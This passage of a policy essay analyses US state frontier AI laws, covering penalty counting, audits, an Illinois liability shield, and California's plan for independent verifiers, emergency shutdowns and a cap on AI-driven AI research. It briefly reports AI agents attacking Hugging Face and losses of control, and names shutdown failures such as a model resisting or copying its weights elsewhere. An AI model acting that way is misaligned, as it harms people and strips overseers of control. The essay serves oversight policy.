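California courts have sometimes counted many violations in a single case. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted individual misleading communications as separate violations. An appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The state's accusation that OpenAI misled the public could therefore lead to a much larger penalty than its accusation about the attack.

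The maximum fine under the state AI laws also depends on how violations are counted. If a developer promised to monitor every test and missed 80, a court might treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million in California. If the court counted 80 violations, the maximum would be $80 million in California and could be $238 million in Illinois, assuming that every violation after the first counted as "subsequent". The Illinois Act has no rule for counting violations, and no court has yet decided the question under any of the three laws.

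### Audits and frameworks in private lawsuits

The three state AI laws leave penalties to the attorney general. The Illinois Act states that it creates no private right to sue, but it does not change people's existing rights. Someone harmed by an AI model could still sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care that caused the harm.

A framework could become important evidence in such a case. US courts generally let a jury consider that a company broke its own safety rules, although the rules don't define reasonable care by themselves. Suppose attackers used a model from the hypothetical Company C to make a virus. The victims' lawyers could show the jury that the company had promised an outside test of its filter but released the model without waiting for it. They would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack.

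Company A, with its threshold of 50 workable plans and no filter, would have followed its framework perfectly, but its victims could argue that the framework itself was careless. A jury could agree, because following usual practice is not a complete defense under *The T.J. Hooper*.

Audits raise the same issue. California's SB 813, in its first version as an AI bill, would have created a legal presumption that a developer took reasonable care if a state-designated private organization had certified its model. Victims would have had to overcome that presumption, which would have been hard without the evidence the certifier had seen. Developers would have paid for certification and benefited greatly from it.

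The final law treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" whether a developer took due care. A developer can show a jury a favorable audit, and the victims can respond that the auditor checked only the company's procedures, not the model. Victims could also use an unfavorable audit as evidence against the developer.

This is a sensible compromise while audits vary so much in quality. It gives a company some reason to choose a lenient auditor, since a favorable audit is useful evidence and an unfavorable one could be damaging, but a court can hear how the auditor did the work.

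Illinois's audits could have a similar effect from 2028. People suing a developer could use the published version of its audit report, and a court might order the developer to hand over the full report.

### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

A separate Illinois bill would have given developers much stronger protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

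- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The bill defines critical harm much as the original RAISE bill did, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would therefore remove liability for ordinary negligence in the worst cases. If a developer's model seriously injured 100 people, the victims would have to prove recklessness or intent, whereas 99 victims could sue for negligence.

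The developer would write the protocol itself. The bill requires only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, including actions it "may take" if a model reaches a threshold. Company A could meet these requirements without changing its threshold or adding a filter. The protection also depends on following the protocol before release, so a developer that stopped monitoring after release might keep the protection unless its conduct was reckless.

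A developer would not need the new documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It would also be treated as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework. A company that followed the framework it wrote for California's SB 53 might therefore gain immunity in Illinois, even though SB 53 contains no such immunity.

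A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify in more demanding ways, by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by signing an agreement letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results for released ones. These options would give an outside body some evidence to examine, but the bill doesn't make the protection depend on what that body finds. A developer could qualify even if federal testers had warned that its model was dangerous.

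Some protection from liability could persuade companies to publish more about their safety practices, and without it the threat of enormous damages might discourage a careful company from releasing useful models. But the threat of a lawsuit matters most for catastrophes, since a $1 million fine means little to a large developer. SB 315 requires similar documents without giving developers this protection.

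## What a complete statutory specification would contain

In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's Government Operations Agency has gone further than any legislature toward describing a frontier AI law with all four parts of an enforceable duty. The recommendations are dated November 16, 2026, and Governor Newsom released them on November 18. Each developer now writes its own safety standard, whereas under this plan the state would set minimum standards for all developers. The state would still have to write those standards, so nobody yet knows how safe a model would have to be.

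None of this is law. CalMatters reports that legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly.

### California's November plan

SB 53 gives no state body a general power to write binding safety rules, and it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) listed both gaps in January. The agency's plan would close them.

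UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Illinois officials will normally get only a redacted report. The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

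According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to prove that they complied, and a court could bar any developer that couldn't from developing its models further until it did. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and openly campaigns for the California plan.

It is not entirely clear which companies the standards would cover. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin and UA.News describe rules for large frontier developers. The narrower reading is more plausible, because the agency also recommends a new way to decide which developers are large. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, says that heavy spending on AI research would be enough to count as large, whatever the company's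 revenue (statement in Governor of California's *What they are saying*, 2026). Under the current state laws, a company could spend billions of dollars training a model and escape the framework duty because it has not sold anything yet.

Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, usually within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It might also have had to report each of the 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted to, so drafters would need a definition that excludes trivial cases so that serious ones aren't overlooked.

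The emergency shutdown power has more detailed limits. State officials could order a shutdown if the developer was not acting and they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Each large developer would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models, which an outside evaluator would check. The developer would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model that resists or has copied its weights elsewhere.

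SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar shutdown requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the governor's change of mind to growing public alarm over AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

### A cap on AI that builds AI

The most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The proposal would require developers to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI models doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

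A share of computing power is much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, but the result depends on what counts as AI research. Suppose AI agents doing research use 30,000 of a company's 100,000 chips. If 10,000 of those 30,000 chips run agents that repair training code, the company can lower its reported share from 30% to 20% by relabeling that work "product engineering".

A cap on the share would also not limit the total. A company held to 20% could double the research its models do by buying another 100,000 chips. A cap on the amount of computing would prevent that, but the state would have to choose a number that made sense for companies of very different sizes.

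Becerra's statement welcoming the plan mentioned standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers. It did not mention this cap.

### Who would write the tests

Under the plan, the Legislature would tell the state to write standards, and private IVOs would then write the tests. If the standard were that a model must not "materially" help a novice make a biological weapon, one IVO might allow 20 workable virus plans from 100 volunteers and another might allow 40. Developers could therefore still choose a lenient IVO.

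Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. CalMatters reports that the agency suggests considering a system in which state officials assign them. Who selects and pays the IVOs matters more here than in Illinois, because an IVO would write part of the criterion as well as apply it. The state could solve much of the problem by publishing one approved test for each risk and requiring every IVO to use it as a minimum.

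### Other proposals

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others came out six days before the date on the agency's plan and is less ambitious. It leaves SB 53 largely unchanged and addresses how officials should carry it out, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to prioritize incidents. A rule on detail would make frameworks easier to check but would not set a required level of safety. Ziosi and others also want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

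The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change how employers behaved. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18. A frontier AI law could fail in the same way if developers decided which of their models needed a test.

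Miranda Bogen, one of the paper's writers, also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The same article describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. OpenAI supports the bill. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that other bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, evaluations before release or a way to shut models down, but that none has become law.

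| Proposal | Duty | Evaluation criterion | Verifier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California agency's plan | Meet state standards, report incidents, be able to shut models down | Left to the state, and then to IVOs | Licensed IVOs, with unredacted findings for the state; selection and payment left to the Legislature | Orders to correct problems, emergency shutdowns, court limits on further development |
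| Carnegie report | Keeps SB 53's duties | More clarity on how detailed a framework must be | A stronger supply of evaluators | Keeps SB 53's penalties |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Proposes no single duty | Must cover the risks and harms that matter most | Must be hard for industry to capture | Must be strong enough to change what companies do |
| FRONTIER Act | Host outside evaluators | Still open | Evaluators inside the company; who licenses and pays them is still open | Whether fixes would be mandatory is still open |

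None of the four says what result a model must achieve.

### One duty in full

A hypothetical law based on the virus-planning trial can show what a complete duty might look like. It would bar a large frontier developer from releasing a model until the developer has shown that the model, with its safeguards, does not give novices substantial help in planning the production of a dangerous virus.

| Entry | What the law would say | How well present knowledge supports it |
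|---|---|---|
| Required result | Fewer than 20 in 100 novices can produce a workable plan | The number is a guess |
| Test method | Volunteers use the version the public will get, with the best known tricks for getting around its filters. A comparison group uses only the internet. Experts mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them | Well supported as a way to run a trial, but nobody knows how well written plans predict real attacks |
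| Confidence | 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit | The arithmetic is sound, and 95% is a convention |
| Who may revise it | A state agency, which reviews the test every six months and publishes its reasons | Well supported, except for the six months |
| Verifier | An IVO that the state assigns | Supported by experiments in other industries |
| Access | The model with and without its filters, every plan and all test logs, with an unredacted report to the state | Well supported |
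| Deadline to correct a failure | No release until the model passes. If it fails a later test, 48 hours to restrict access and 30 days to fix it | The periods are guesses |
| Penalty | A fine for each day of violation, set as a share of the company's revenue, plus a court order to stop | The formula is sound, but its inputs are guesses |

The confidence requirement makes the test stricter than a plain 20% limit. To show with 95% confidence that a model's true rate is below 20%, a developer running a trial with 100 volunteers needs 13 or fewer workable plans. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the trial would produce 13 or fewer 4.7% of the time, and 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail about two times in three, even though it is within the limit. The developer could reduce that risk by paying for a larger trial. With 400 volunteers, the model could pass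 with up to 66 workable plans, or 16.5%.

Company A, with 30 plans and no filter, would fail. Companies B and C would have to repeat the trial with their filters on. All three would face the same limit, and Company C would no longer be worse off for having promised more.

A model whose weights anyone can download would have to pass the trial without any filters, because users can remove them and the developer can't restrict access once people have copies.

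A trial like this takes weeks, so the agency might want a quicker test to decide which models need it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A test that excused only models weaker than an expert would probably excuse hardly any frontier models now.

### Guesses in the specification

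The limit of 20 is the weakest entry because no evidence shows that 20 is safe or that 25 is unsafe. It is easy to explain, since it is four times the five plans that volunteers produced with ordinary internet access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. The legislature should say that the limit is a choice about how cautious to be.

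Finding a qualified verifier could be harder than the table suggests. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the association of leading developers, says that outside assessors may be especially helpful in highly specialized or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. But a California IVO might lack the same data or expertise, and a state can't make federal agencies share classified knowledge about biological weapons.

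The fine needed to deter a violation depends on how likely the state is to detect it. If releasing a model early raises a company's revenue by 2%, and the state has a one-in-four chance of detecting the violation, the fine must exceed 8% of each day's revenue. If an evaluator inside the company raised that chance to 90%, the threshold would fall to about 2.2%, so giving the verifier good access lets a state deter violations with much smaller fines.

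The 30-day deadline involves a trade-off that nobody has measured. A shorter deadline could lead to a hasty repair that fails in a new way, and a longer one would extend the time customers go without a model they may depend on.

### Outdated tests and conflicting states

A common objection is that early standards would lock in bad tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has a similar worry about the skills AI assessors need. It argues in a report, described in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, that assessors may miss new risks if the field defines those skills too rigidly.

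The specification above deals with this by leaving the test out of the statute and requiring the agency to review the test. A test can still become obsolete between reviews, so an IVO should also have to report dangers that the test doesn't cover.

States may also set conflicting rules. Different deadlines are a small problem, because a company that must report an incident within 48 hours in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois can report to all three within 48. Different tests would cost more. If California required a trial that assessed written plans and New York required one in which volunteers worked at a laboratory bench, developers would have to run two trials for each model.

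*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) describes an expert report that Newsom commissioned, published in June 2025. The report acknowledged that aligning standards across jurisdictions reduces the burden on developers, but stressed that states have a fundamental duty to keep their residents safe. States could reduce the burden and still protect residents by agreeing on a test and setting their own limits. A developer whose model produced 13 plans in the shared test would know immediately whether it had passed in each state.

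### Industry influence

Whoever writes the standard can shape it to suit themselves. When the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people who assess AI systems, participants from several organizations suggested that their own organization was best placed to lead the work on standards. AI companies have an even larger interest in shaping it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to follow but that keep new competitors out.

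Experts also move between the organizations involved. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and the state needs people who know the field. But the field is small, so it is hard to find a standard-setter with no ties to a developer.

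Money is a more direct problem for verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They add that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares in those companies.

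State assignment of IVOs, revocable licenses and unredacted findings would all help. The agency also suggests a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, to fund public computing for AI research. That seems unwise if developers decide how much auditing to buy, because it would make each hour more expensive.

### Too few experts

Wiblin, who supports the plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. But checking one duty wouldn't take very many. If eight developers each released four major models a year, and a team of six spent 20 working days on the virus trial for each model, the trials would take 3,840 person-days a year, or about 17 people working full time. Four such risks would need nearly 70.

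The state would also need its own experts to write the standards and read the findings. If it can't hire enough of them to cover every risk at once, it can start with a few risks. AVERI interprets the agency's plan as having IVOs first monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Outside inspection has started small and grown before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an inspection association after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It was the first of the TÜV organizations that now check cars and medical devices. But steam boilers had been in use for well over a century by then, so inspectors had far more experience of how they failed than anyone has with frontier AI.

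### Federal law and the courts

Federal law could override any of this. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If a federal law set a limit of 25 workable plans, California could keep its stricter limit of 20 if the federal limit were a floor, but California's limit would be void if the federal one were a ceiling.

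Neither a weak federal ceiling nor a strong federal law looks likely for now. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 election. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strict law that President Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as a duty to protect model weights from theft, could get that much support.

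The courts are the nearer threat. The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes. Companies could sue as well. Wiblin expects three kinds of challenge:

- Free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and other controversial content. A duty to give a regulator test results would probably be safer than a duty to publish opinions about risk.
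- Reach beyond California. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The ruling helps California regulate models sold there, but offers less support for controlling research that a company does elsewhere.
- Due process. A shutdown order would take effect before the company had a hearing. The Supreme Court has allowed that in emergencies since at least 1908, when it let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold store without a prior hearing. The plan's provisions for court review and for lifting the order would make it easier to defend.

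A precise criterion would also help in court, because a judge could more easily uphold a shutdown if the model had failed a published test than if an official simply considered it dangerous.

### Statute or agency

A number in a statute gives developers the most certainty, because only another law can change it and they can plan for it years ahead. Voters can also see which legislators supported it. But legislators seldom have the expertise to choose the number, and they are slow to correct it. By default, a California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure can take effect the day the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

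An agency can move faster than a legislature. In California it must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment on a proposed rule, and it can adopt a temporary emergency rule within weeks. But developers may then face a limit that changes while they are training a model, and the people who set it don't answer directly to voters. A new governor could also appoint officials who quietly relax the rules.

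A proposed California ballot initiative would delegate broad authority to a commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, the commission would review AI companies' plans for preventing harms as different as job losses and loss of human control, and certify companies every year. It would also write the criteria for expanding a model's capabilities, and could delay some expansions. These decisions are as much political as technical, so leaving them to a commission is hard to justify.

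California courts let the Legislature delegate to an agency if it makes the basic policy decisions itself and gives the agency adequate guidance. That division is sensible for AI too. The Legislature would decide policy questions, such as how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain, who must prove compliance and how large a fine can be. The agency would decide technical questions that may need new answers every few months, such as which virus the volunteers should plan for, how long they get and how experts mark their answers. The limit of 20 involves both policy and technical judgment. The statute could require that a model not give novices much more help than the internet does, and the agency could work out the number.

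Congress would have to be especially clear about any such delegation, because in 2024 federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the law should first impose the duty to undergo an outside assessment and leave the criteria to later regulation, because no authoritative standard exists yet. That order makes sense, but developers could spend years under a duty with no measure of compliance while the agency writes one. A legislature can prevent this with a default. In 1984 Congress banned land disposal of many hazardous wastes from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had decided by then how companies could do it safely. An AI law could similarly apply the limit of 20 plans from a fixed date unless the agency had adopted a better measure. Developers that disliked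 the limit would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time.
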